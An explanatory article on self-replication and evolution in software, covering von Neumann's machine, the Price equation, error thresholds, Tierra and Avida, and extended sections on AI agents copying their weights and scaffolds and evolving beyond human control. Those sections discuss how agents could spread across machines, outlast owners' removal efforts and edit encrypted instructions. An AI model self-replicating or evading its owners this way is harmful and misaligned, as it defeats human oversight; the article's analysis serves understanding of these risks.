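# Self-replication and open-ended improvement in self-modifying software

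## Copying, selection and improvement: the basic distinctions

Self-replication and improvement by selection are separate processes, and software can undergo either one without the other. A computer can copy a file a million times without improving it. If a programmer instead makes a hundred altered versions of the file, runs each on a test and deletes all but the best scorer, the survivor may well beat the original, even though the file cannot copy itself. Living things do both at once, so biologists rarely need to distinguish the two. People who study self-copying programs, automated programming or AI agents that edit their own code must do so constantly. Most of their vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology, and some comes from a theory of machines that the mathematician John von Neumann developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

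### The terms

A system self-replicates when it produces a working copy of itself that can in turn produce working copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) sets out the biologist Richard Dawkins's broader definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A page copied on a photocopier fits that definition but does not self-replicate, because the photocopier makes the copy.

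How much help a self-replicator may have is less clear. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, treats this as a matter of degree, where the thing that reproduces contains part of the copying procedure and its surroundings supply the rest. This is the only workable view for software, since every program depends on a processor and an operating system that it did not build. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead requires a system to make its copy independently of anything else. Taken literally, that excludes all living things. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a virus uses its host's whole metabolism, and that people need a mate and a diet with the right amino acids.

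Evolution by natural selection requires variation, heredity and selection as well as copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats Darwin's example of a wolf population in which longer-legged animals catch more prey, rear more cubs and pass on their long legs, so long legs spread. The difference in leg length is variation, and its inheritance by the cubs is heredity. A wolf that loses a leg in a trap still has four-legged cubs, so that difference is variation without heredity. Selection is any process by which some variants leave more descendants, or more often survive a cull, because of their traits rather than luck. Fitness is the number of viable descendants a variant leaves, where "viable" means able to reproduce in turn, so a program that writes out a thousand broken copies has a fitness of zero.

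None of these definitions mentions improvement.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's lectures, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), start from a puzzle about complexity. Over long periods, organisms have produced more elaborate descendants. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, each generation of machine-building machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann wanted to specify, down to its elementary parts, a machine that avoided this decline.

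His machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts. It has three components and a tape. The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting what is on it. The control unit, C, runs the other two in order: B makes two copies of φ(X), A builds X and uses up one copy in doing so, and C fastens the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. So far the machine has only made something else. But A, B and C work for any X, and X can therefore be the machine A + B + C:

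(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The right-hand side is the offspring. In this version the parent loses its own tape. If the copier makes three copies, the parent and offspring end up equally equipped.

Self-replication here depends on using the description twice. A interprets it as building instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. Without the second use, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, credits the double use with preventing this regress. Von Neumann also answered the objection that his argument was circular by pointing out that he had specified A, B and C before choosing any particular X. A quine, a program that prints its own source text, uses a similar method. It typically holds a string and uses it once as a template and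 once as the text to insert into the template.

The scheme also shows which changes a lineage can inherit. Suppose the machine has a fourth component, D, which does some unrelated job and is described on the tape. A random change to A, B or C in the machine itself will usually stop it reproducing. A random change to the tape appears in the child. The child is sterile if the change is in the description of A, B or C, but a change in the description of D gives it an altered D that it can pass on. Taylor adds that the copier leaves room for growth, because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length.

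Von Neumann thought the capacity for heritable change belonged in the definition of self-reproduction, since otherwise a growing crystal would qualify. For software, it is more useful to treat the two as separate properties, because programs that copy themselves perfectly are common and some do serious damage.

### Four combinations

| | No selection for improvement | Selection for improvement |
|---|---|---|
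| Copies itself | a computer worm | a digital organism |
| Does not copy itself | an ordinary program | a bus timetable bred by a genetic algorithm |

On 25 January 2003 a worm known as Slammer or Sapphire began to spread among machines running Microsoft's database software. According to CAIDA, an internet measurement group, the worm sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, every vulnerable machine that received one began doing the same, and the worm had no other payload. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one infected machine becomes about 130 within a minute. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts in ten minutes. By the strict definition its copies were viable offspring, but they gained no abilities that the original lacked.

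The biologist Thomas Ray wrote in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that such programs are "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". He explained that ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost none of its possible strings run, so a random change nearly always produces a program that doesn't run. But Ray did not think this guaranteed that machine code could never evolve. He confined his own self-copying programs to a simulated computer, and his most urgent reason was the danger that evolving machine code might produce worms that nobody could eradicate because their code kept changing.

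The timetable is Hintze's example of the opposite case. In *Time scheduling of transit systems with transfer considerations using genetic algorithms*, Deb and Chakroborty (1998) set out to minimise the total time that bus passengers spend waiting. A genetic algorithm scores each candidate solution in a population, makes altered copies and mixtures of the better ones, discards the rest and repeats. The method appeals to transit planners because the problem is hard to solve exactly. *Optimal Scheduling of Urban Transit Systems Using Genetic Algorithms* (1995) reports that even a single transfer station makes the problem too large and nonlinear for classical techniques to handle easily. The timetables improve over the generations, but like the page on the photocopier, they cannot copy themselves, and the surrounding program does all the copying.

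Ray's own programs did both. His system, Tierra, began with an 80-instruction ancestor that only copied itself and competed with its descendants for processor time and memory. To avoid the brittleness, he designed a machine language of 32 instructions in which programs locate code by matching patterns instead of using exact numerical addresses. Occasional errors introduced variation, and later populations included parasites. Taylor fits these programs into von Neumann's scheme by treating the string of instructions as the tape. Tierra's operating system then provides most of the constructor and the control unit, so a program needs to contain only the copier and the code for whatever else it does.

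A spreadsheet program neither copies nor improves itself. Its developers improve it by rewriting it, which is design. Design becomes harder to distinguish from selection when the developers generate many versions automatically and keep whichever scores best.

### Where variants come from, and what chooses among them

Variation is blind when changes arise without regard to whether they will help, as with copying errors in Tierra. It is directed when, for example, an engineer, or a language model that has read the code and the failed tests, proposes a change because it is likely to help. Harris (2026) writes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI system that designs its successor may produce one that bears little resemblance to it after a single generation.

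Directed variation ought to be faster, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when it is. In the paper's model, a population must adjust its behaviour after the environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals cannot alter the behaviour they inherit, so selection can only spread a good behaviour that some individual already has, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if that behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, an individual generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best for further learning. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Generating more variants always helps, but on hard problems the gain is limited. These theorems apply to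 a simplified population and do not give speeds for any actual AI system.

Directing the changes does not guarantee progress either. Harris models self-designing AI systems as a branching tree of programs. The basic model allows fitness to fall at every step, with each program designing a less fit successor. Fitness rises to its maximum only under further assumptions, including that every program has some chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

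A separate distinction concerns what does the selecting. In natural selection, nobody scores the variants, and those that leave more descendants become common. In the timetable case, a formula decides. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies this distinction to AI. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the open environment. Ray preferred natural selection because it could discover ways of surviving that no programmer would have thought to reward. That same capacity is a problem for anyone worried about control. According to Harris, people's control over the process lies in computing resources, because they can decide which successors to run even though they cannot dictate which ones a program will propose.

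Either kind of variation can occur with either kind of selection. Genetic algorithms usually combine random changes with an outside score, and Tierra combined random changes with natural selection. A language model that rewrites code combines directed changes with an outside score when a test suite determines which version is kept. The remaining pairing, directed changes with natural selection, would occur if AI systems designed their own successors and competed for computers with nobody in charge, which is an extreme form of the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues want regulation before anything of the kind appears, though they grant in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

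### Weights and scaffold

An AI agent built on a language model has two separable parts, the weights and the scaffold. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the neural network behaves, and they are stored in a large file. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. It feeds the model text, carries out the commands the model writes and stores the model's notes.

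A language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it cannot copy them by itself. If its scaffold has access to the file system, the agent can copy the weight file and start a new instance. Because the copy is exact, Hintze classes this as self-replication without evolution, which puts it in the same cell of the table as Slammer. If the model instead runs on a company's servers, the agent may be able to copy its scaffold, but the copy works only for as long as the company answers its requests.

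Changing the weights also differs from changing the scaffold. New weights generally come from training, which is expensive, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. A scaffold is mostly text, which a language model can rewrite and test far more cheaply. Partly for that reason, several systems select on scaffolds. Two examples in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) are AgentBreeder, which maintains a population of scaffolds for groups of agents, and HarnessBank, which varies prompts, stored knowledge, tools and runtime controls and keeps an archive of verified versions. Hintze observes that in systems that evolve agents' code, the language model produces the mutations but does not itself reproduce.

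Agents may therefore still be able to evolve when their weights are copied exactly. Two agents with identical weights may have different scaffolds (prompts and code), and if each copies its scaffold along with its weights, the difference is heritable.

### What "better" can mean

Von Neumann opened his unfinished manuscript with five questions about automata. He expected to answer yes to those on construction and self-reproduction. The fifth was whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He made no such prediction about it, because the answer would mean little until someone defined "efficiency".

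One possible meaning of improvement is better copying, which means leaving more viable offspring, or the same number with fewer resources. When self-replicators compete only to leave descendants, selection favors only this kind of improvement. Hintze followed a lineage of small self-replicating language models that came to need far fewer resources to copy. Meanwhile, a story carried in their genome lost its title and some of its words because selection did not depend on the story.

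A variant can also be better because it gets a better score, which is the kind of improvement a genetic algorithm produces, or because it better achieves the goal the people running the process intended. These two are easy to confuse. For example, a transit authority wants good bus service, and waiting time is a reasonable measure of it. But a timetable could reduce scheduled waiting time by making connections so tight that one late bus would break them all.

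Lo and Zhao extend their model to this situation by giving the agent an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent keeps improving quickly by the evaluator's measure, but its behaviour settles on the wrong target, and generating more variants only makes this happen sooner. In their model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

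## When copying leads to evolution: heredity, variation and errors

A population of programs can copy itself for years without changing. It changes when variation, heredity and selection are all present. Around 1970, George Price found an equation that gives the exact size of that change.

### The Price equation

In the form that Frank (2012) derives in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it reads:

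w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as a program's length, z̄ is its average among the parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. Fitness, w, is the number of viable copies a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, which equals the average of w × z over all parents minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. For a single parent, Δz is the average trait of its copies minus its own trait. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average of w × Δz over all parents, so parents with more copies have more weight.

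Suppose there are three programs, and only the first has a certain trait. If z is 1 for a program with the trait and 0 for one without it, z̄ is the share of programs that have the trait, here 1/3. The three programs leave 4, 1 and 1 copies and are then deleted, so average fitness is 2. The average of w × z is 4/3, and subtracting 2 × 1/3 leaves a covariance of 2/3. If every copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero, and the change in z̄ is the covariance divided by average fitness, or 1/3. The trait's share rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Counting directly gives the same result, since four of the six copies have the trait.

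If half of the first program's copies lose the trait, Δz for that parent is −1/2. The transmission term is then (4 × −1/2)/3 = −2/3, which cancels the selection term. Two of the six copies have the trait, the same share as before, even though the program with the trait still leaves four times as many copies as each rival. If instead all three programs are identical, the covariance is zero however many copies each one leaves. Faithful copying makes the transmission term zero as well, so a program that copies itself perfectly never improves.

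The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so some critics call it empty. They compare it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this explanation is useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game. The equation shows where any change in a population must have come from, but it cannot predict what the population will do, because somebody must first find out how many copies each variant leaves and how those copies differ from it.

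The transmission term covers everything apart from selection. Blind variation usually makes the term negative for a useful trait, while directed variation can make it positive. If every agent improved its own scaffold before copying it, the average would rise even if all agents left the same number of copies, and the Price equation would count that rise as transmission. This change may itself involve selection within each agent, as in Lo and Zhao's agent-directed evolution, where each agent chooses among variants of itself. Frank explains that when each unit contains a population, a second Price equation can split the unit's Δz into selection and transmission within it.

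### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, so w can take the place of z. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, and if copies inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the transmission term disappears. What remains is:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. In the example, fitnesses of 4, 1 and 1 have an average of 2 and a variance of 2, so average fitness rises by 1, to 3. It reaches about 3.67 in the following generation and then approaches 4. It cannot exceed 4 because exact copying produces no new variants, so selection can only make the best of the original programs more common.

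Mutation supplies new variants, but the theorem no longer holds when it occurs. As Harris shows, the equation then regains its transmission term, which is the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents. If half the copies of the best program mutate and have a fitness of 1, the term is −1 and average fitness stays at 2. If mutation does more damage, average fitness falls. In a population with blind mutation, average fitness settles at the level where gains from selection balance losses from mutation.

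### Too many errors

How much mutation a population can bear depends on the length of what it copies. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971). Suppose a sequence has N symbols and the copier gets each one right with probability q. The chance of a perfect copy is then q multiplied by itself N times, or q^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. If the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as the others, it can hold its place only while σ × q^N is greater than 1, because below that its perfect copies no longer keep pace with its rivals. Rearranging gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

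N_max = ln σ / −ln q ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 1 percent per symbol, the maximum length is 2.3 divided by 0.01, or about 230 symbols. A hundredfold advantage only doubles this limit, to about 460, while cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises it to about 2,300. Copying accuracy therefore affects the limit far more than the size of the advantage does. Beyond this limit, which biologists call the error threshold, mutants displace the best sequence and the population loses its accumulated information.

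The threshold poses a puzzle about the origin of life. A molecule needs elaborate machinery to copy itself more accurately, but the instructions for that machinery are too long to survive inaccurate copying. Software avoids this problem because the hardware and operating system check for errors, so the program need not contain code to do it. The Slammer worm is 376 bytes long, or 3,008 bits. By Eigen's formula, a program of that size with a tenfold advantage could survive one wrong bit in every 1,300, and ordinary computers copy far more accurately than that.

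Some errors do no harm, so the limit on the error rate is slightly higher. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005) extended the formula to include λ, the fraction of single changes that leave the molecule's function intact. The paper also describes a simulation of about 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 symbols long, in which molecules that folded into the right shape reproduced ten times as fast as the rest. If every change were harmful, the threshold would be an error rate of about 3 percent. In the simulation λ was about 0.4, for which the extended formula predicts a threshold of 5 percent. The population failed at an error rate between 4.5 and 4.8 percent.

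A more basic objection is to the assumption that one sequence is excellent and all the others are equally poor. Altenberg (2019) argues in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* that the sudden collapse results from this assumption. In his counterexample, each wrong symbol multiplies fitness by the same factor, and there is no length limit. If each error halves fitness and the copier gets 1 percent of symbols wrong, his formula implies that about 2 percent of the symbols are wrong at equilibrium, whether the sequence has 200 symbols or 10,000. Hardly any copy of the longer sequence is perfect, but most of the information survives. The errors may still drive the population extinct, which Altenberg treats as a separate condition.

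The picture that fits best depends on the kind of software. Ordinary machine code, which Ray found brittle, is close to Eigen's needle in a haystack. Neural networks seem to lie somewhere between the two pictures. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports an experiment in which many mutations were lethal and many others were neutral or only slightly harmful, much as in yeast and viruses.

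### Survival of the flattest

Even below the threshold, the error rate affects which variant wins. Suppose one program makes 15 copies in the time another makes 10, but mutations are more likely to break its copies. At a low mutation rate, 5 percent of the fast program's copies fail and 1 percent of the slow program's, so the fast program wins by an average of 14.25 working copies to 9.9. At a higher rate, 50 percent of the fast program's copies fail and 10 percent of the slow program's, so the slow program wins by 9 to 7.5.

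Biologists picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are similar genomes. A fragile program sits on a narrow peak and a robust one on a broad plateau. Under Harris's formula for bell-shaped peaks, a population grows at only 38 percent of its best member's rate if genomes vary in two dimensions and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. On a peak ten times as broad, it grows at 90 percent of its best member's rate. A population on the broad peak therefore grows faster even if that peak is only half as high, an effect known as "survival of the flattest".

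*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes a test of the idea with digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Ray's Tierra. The researchers bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 cases, the slower copier won once the mutation rate was high enough. The self-copying neural networks changed in a similar way during their run at a high mutation rate, as the share of mutations that killed them fell and the share with little or no effect grew.

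### Too few errors

A lineage can also suffer fewer harmful mutations by mutating less often. Selection tends to favour lower mutation rates, and the population can stop adapting as a result.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied the problem in Avida, a widely used system for digital organisms. They first held the mutation rate fixed at each of 15 values, from one mutation per 100,000 genomes to ten per genome, for about 15,000 generations. The populations that ended up fittest had a rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome. The researchers then let the rate evolve, starting some populations above this optimum and others below it. Both groups ended far below it, and those that started above it passed through it on the way down. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness averaged 4.61 for populations that started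 above the optimum, 1.23 for those that started below it, and 14.45 for those held at it.

Clune and colleagues put organisms with the optimal mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating type drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs. Harmful mutations reduce fitness in every generation, whereas a useful mutation may not appear for a long time, and the lineage that could have produced it may die out first.

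Whether mutation rates fall too low depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. On simple landscapes, where a lineage could reach higher fitness through a series of improvements, mutation rates evolved to near the optimum. They fell too low when the researchers added wide valleys, which forced a lineage to pass through worse variants to reach better ones. In one set of contests on such a landscape, a type with a quarter of the optimal mutation rate took over in 24 of 250. When the researchers placed a single optimal-rate organism on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage no longer had to wait for the useful mutation, the low-rate type never took over. The decline also reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate means a longer wait for the next useful mutation, which gives still lower rates more time to spread.

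Living things have not reduced their mutation rates to zero. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not eliminated mutation, given that most mutations with any effect are harmful. According to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, he thought the question could not be answered at the time. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) discusses two explanations. The first is that checking and repairing DNA takes resources, and beyond some point further accuracy uses more than it saves. The second, called the drift barrier, is that once mutation is rare, a slight further reduction brings such a small advantage that chance outweighs it in a population of limited size. Across animals, the mutation rate per generation ranges from about one error per billion base pairs to one per hundred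 million.

Neither obstacle prevents a computer from copying without errors. Checking a copied file against the original takes little computation, and a program can copy itself exactly from the start instead of reducing its errors by ever smaller steps. In the fixed-rate Avida runs, the experimenters imposed mutation from outside, so selection could not remove it. Where programs control their own mutation rate, nothing comparable keeps it above zero, and some populations of self-copying language models have switched their mutation off.

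### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on AI risk, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that something can copy itself and compete without evolving. People who write about the far future sometimes assume otherwise. He starts from a remark by Perry Metzger that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves out how much pressure there is, which he calculates using the selection term of Price's equation.

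Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes produce spin-offs and often die. But a spin-off may have little in common with its parent, since much of a company's character comes from its executives, who cannot be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on the results of at most about four earlier generations, whereas DNA keeps its information for millions. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can selection favour a second gene that depends on the first. He concludes that the complicated features of companies come mainly from human design. He says people supply elaborate "mutations" of perhaps a thousand bits, and bankruptcy adds a few bits of selection.

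Yudkowsky's other case, which is closer to software, involves microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from a digital instruction file. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed that designers encrypt such instructions. Yudkowsky adds that changing even one bit of the encrypted file should scramble the entire decrypted file. Almost any copying error would then produce a machine that does not work, leaving no slightly altered versions for selection to favour. An assembly mistake in the machine's body would not pass to its descendants either, because they would receive the original file, which corresponds to the tape in von Neumann's design.

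Yudkowsky considers one way that faults could be inherited despite the encryption. Without any change to the instructions, a faulty robot arm might build the same fault into its successor's arm, much as a misfolded prion protein makes other proteins misfold. He doubts that this would matter, because such faults would barely affect reproduction. His example is a machine that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million. Even if the fault predicted reproduction perfectly, the covariance between the two would be tiny.

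The number of generations would also be limited. A population that doubled until it had used all of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would double only about 266 times, far fewer than the 768 generations a single 3 percent improvement takes to spread through a population in Yudkowsky's example. Evolution could continue only if machines kept dying and new ones replaced them.

He ends with a list of conditions that together produce enough selection to build complex adaptations. The table paraphrases them and applies each to software that is copied exactly, such as a worm or a file of weights, and to AI agents that copy themselves along with a scaffold they can edit.

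| Condition | Exact copies | Agents with an editable scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | yes | yes, if they can obtain the weights and a computer |
| Their traits vary substantially | no | yes |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | yes, but because their host machines differ | probably |
| Traits and reproduction stay correlated | no, since traits do not vary | depends on how stable the surroundings are |
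| Copies inherit traits accurately over many generations | yes | only if most of the scaffold survives each round of editing |
| New copies often make up a large part of the population | only until free machines run out | the same, unless old copies keep disappearing |
| All this lasts for many generations | no | unknown |

Exact copying fails to meet the second condition for evolution, variation, and most of the later failures follow from this. Software has better heredity than any organism, but the exactness that preserves useful traits also prevents new ones from appearing. Ordinary file copying makes almost no errors, whereas DNA replication makes enough to supply variation but few enough to keep what selection has gained.

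An agent that edits its scaffold gets its variation from deliberate edits rather than copying errors, which weakens two parts of Yudkowsky's argument. First, encryption works against blind errors, but an agent has to decrypt its instructions to run them, and if it can also write to the file, it can change them deliberately and encrypt the result. Preventing that requires a key or permission that the agent does not have. Second, the 768 generations in his example apply to a small advantage spreading through a biological population, whereas a language model can propose a large and useful change in one step, much like the thousand-bit changes that people make to companies. His conclusion about companies would then apply to these agents too, with most of the improvement coming from design and a little from selection.

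However, if an agent rewrites most of its scaffold in every generation, its descendants will resemble it only loosely, and selection will have few inherited improvements to accumulate. Agents that copy their scaffold exactly except for one changed part would meet the heredity condition much better.

How many generations a program goes through depends on how often machines become available to new copies. Spreading from one machine to a million takes only about twenty doublings. If those are all the machines it can infect, new copies need machines that have been cleaned, replaced or newly connected, or ones where they can displace older copies. Owners who keep removing the program therefore create the turnover that continued selection requires, unless they remove it faster than it can spread. Their defences also affect which traits stay useful, since a break-in method that works this month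 may fail after the next security update.

Yudkowsky presents his list of conditions as sufficient for complex adaptations. He does not prove that a harmful change requires all of them, and one commenter on the essay objected that a single step of selection can do damage.

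## What self-replicating programs do when selection acts on copying alone

When replicators compete only to leave copies, any trait that slows copying is a disadvantage, even if it might be useful in other ways. The classic demonstration of this used molecules, and researchers have since run many versions of the experiment with programs.

### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA with three genes, and an enzyme called a replicase copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, so it no longer had to build a virus or infect anything. They wanted to know what would happen if the only demand on the RNA were "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible.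 At first they let copying run for 20 minutes, then moved a small sample to a fresh tube and started again. Over 74 transfers they cut the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, which favoured whichever molecules the replicase finished first.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer yielded RNA that could produce viruses. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83 percent of its length. The replicase now made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because the molecules were shorter, new ones appeared 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would account for about a sixfold gain. Mills and colleagues suggested that the molecule had also come to work better with the replicase.

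The RNA had to keep the parts it needed for copying. Random fragments of it cannot complete the copying process, and according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. Selection for copying could also produce a new trait. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, which hinders RNA copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to the chemical.

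By the strict definition, this RNA did not replicate itself. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the replicase did the copying. The experimenters kept supplying this enzyme no matter how many genes the RNA lost. A program that carries its own copying code can lose that code and still be copied only if another program's code copies it.

### Shorter programs and parasites in Tierra

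The 80-instruction ancestor in Ray's Tierra first locates its own beginning and end by searching memory for the patterns 1111 and 1110, whose digits represent two kinds of instruction that do nothing when executed. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a block of memory of that length, and calls a routine that copies the instructions there one at a time. A "divide" instruction then gives the offspring its own simulated processor. The first copy takes 839 steps. Each later one takes 813 because the parent does not measure itself again.

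Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Once it is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly from oldest to youngest, though programs whose instructions keep causing errors are deleted sooner. In the experiments that Ray studied most closely for ecology, shorter programs had an advantage because they could copy themselves in less processor time. When mutation affected about one program in four per generation, the programs in one population shrank to 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps per copy, a 5.75-fold gain. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. When mutation affected half or all of the programs in each generation, populations often died out, roughly as one would expect from Eigen's error threshold.

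Parasites arose from a one-bit mutation in the ancestor. The mutation changed 1100, the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 and produces a 45-instruction offspring that lacks the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs execute each other's code and only prevents them from overwriting each other's memory. When the short program searches for a copying routine, it finds the nearest match in a neighbour, and that routine copies the short program.

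These parasites harm their hosts only by competing for space and processor time. If they become too common, hosts grow scarce, the parasites' calls fail and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and gave way to 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Cheats of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between those neighbours and capturing control as it passed between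 them.

Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started a community with host programs of 20 sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite.

Ray thought these interactions could drive a self-reinforcing increase in complexity, because every new kind of program changed the conditions for the others. But Taylor notes in *Creativity in Evolution* that Tierra's innovations were all either optimisations or ecological tricks, and he suspects that most systems like it can produce only "more-of-the-same". He argues that parasites appeared because the design of the system and its ancestor made them very easy to find, and the fact that a single flipped bit was enough supports this. The fundamentally new changes Taylor has in mind include sensing a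 new aspect of the surroundings and moving from single cells to many-celled bodies. Tierra's programs had little to sense or use except memory, processor time and one another.

### Why copying favours short programs and parasites

Suppose copying time is proportional to length and a program loses a useless tenth of its code. It can then copy itself in nine-tenths of the time. While the longer version doubles 20 times, the shorter one doubles about 22 times and becomes more than four times as common. The same happens when a program loses code that people might value, such as a routine for solving equations, if that code does not help the program reproduce.

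Parasites take this saving further by dropping their own copying code, since a program that can use a neighbour's does better without it. This works only if hosts copy other programs without checking what they are copying, and if parasites don't become so common that they run out of hosts.

Selection pushes programs to shrink only when extra length is a disadvantage. Ray removed that disadvantage in some runs by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. Programs in those runs stayed at 80-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then grew to about 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million steps. When he gave large programs an advantage, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. These runs show that selection for copying does not always shrink programs, though length alone is no sign of new abilities.

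Useless code can even help copying. In one experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), all the programs shared a single long tape, and execution started at random places on it. The replicators that evolved tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of a short working part. The researchers think this padding probably helps because starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error, and padding makes such a start less likely. The padding also reduces the number of copies a replicator can make, so its length is a compromise.

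### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and most Avida experiments also start from a hand-written program, so their results might depend on the programmers' choices. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, avoided this by searching random Avida programs for replicators. They generated a billion sequences at each of three lengths and counted a sequence as a self-replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. Many sequences failed because they divided into two programs that could not reproduce.

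The search found 170 self-replicators: 6 with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. Finding one particular 15-instruction program by chance would take about 50,000 years at a billion tries per second. The search found 58 in a billion tries, so a great many different sequences can replicate. This is because much of a typical sequence does not affect copying.

Most of the replicators did not copy themselves exactly. With mutation switched off, all six of the shortest made perfect copies, but none of the 15- or 30-instruction ones did, and most of their offspring were shorter than the parent. LaBar and colleagues call these inexact copiers "proto-replicators" because their descendants may become exact copiers. Unlike perfect copiers, they produce variation without any outside source of mutation.

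The researchers then tested whether the replicators could evolve when faster copying was the only advantage. They started ten populations of 3,600 programs from each replicator and let them evolve for 1,000 generations with mutation switched on. Fitness more than doubled for most replicators. LaBar and colleagues classed the other 3 percent or so as sterile. That label is somewhat strong, because a replicator whose fitness rose by half would also have counted as sterile.

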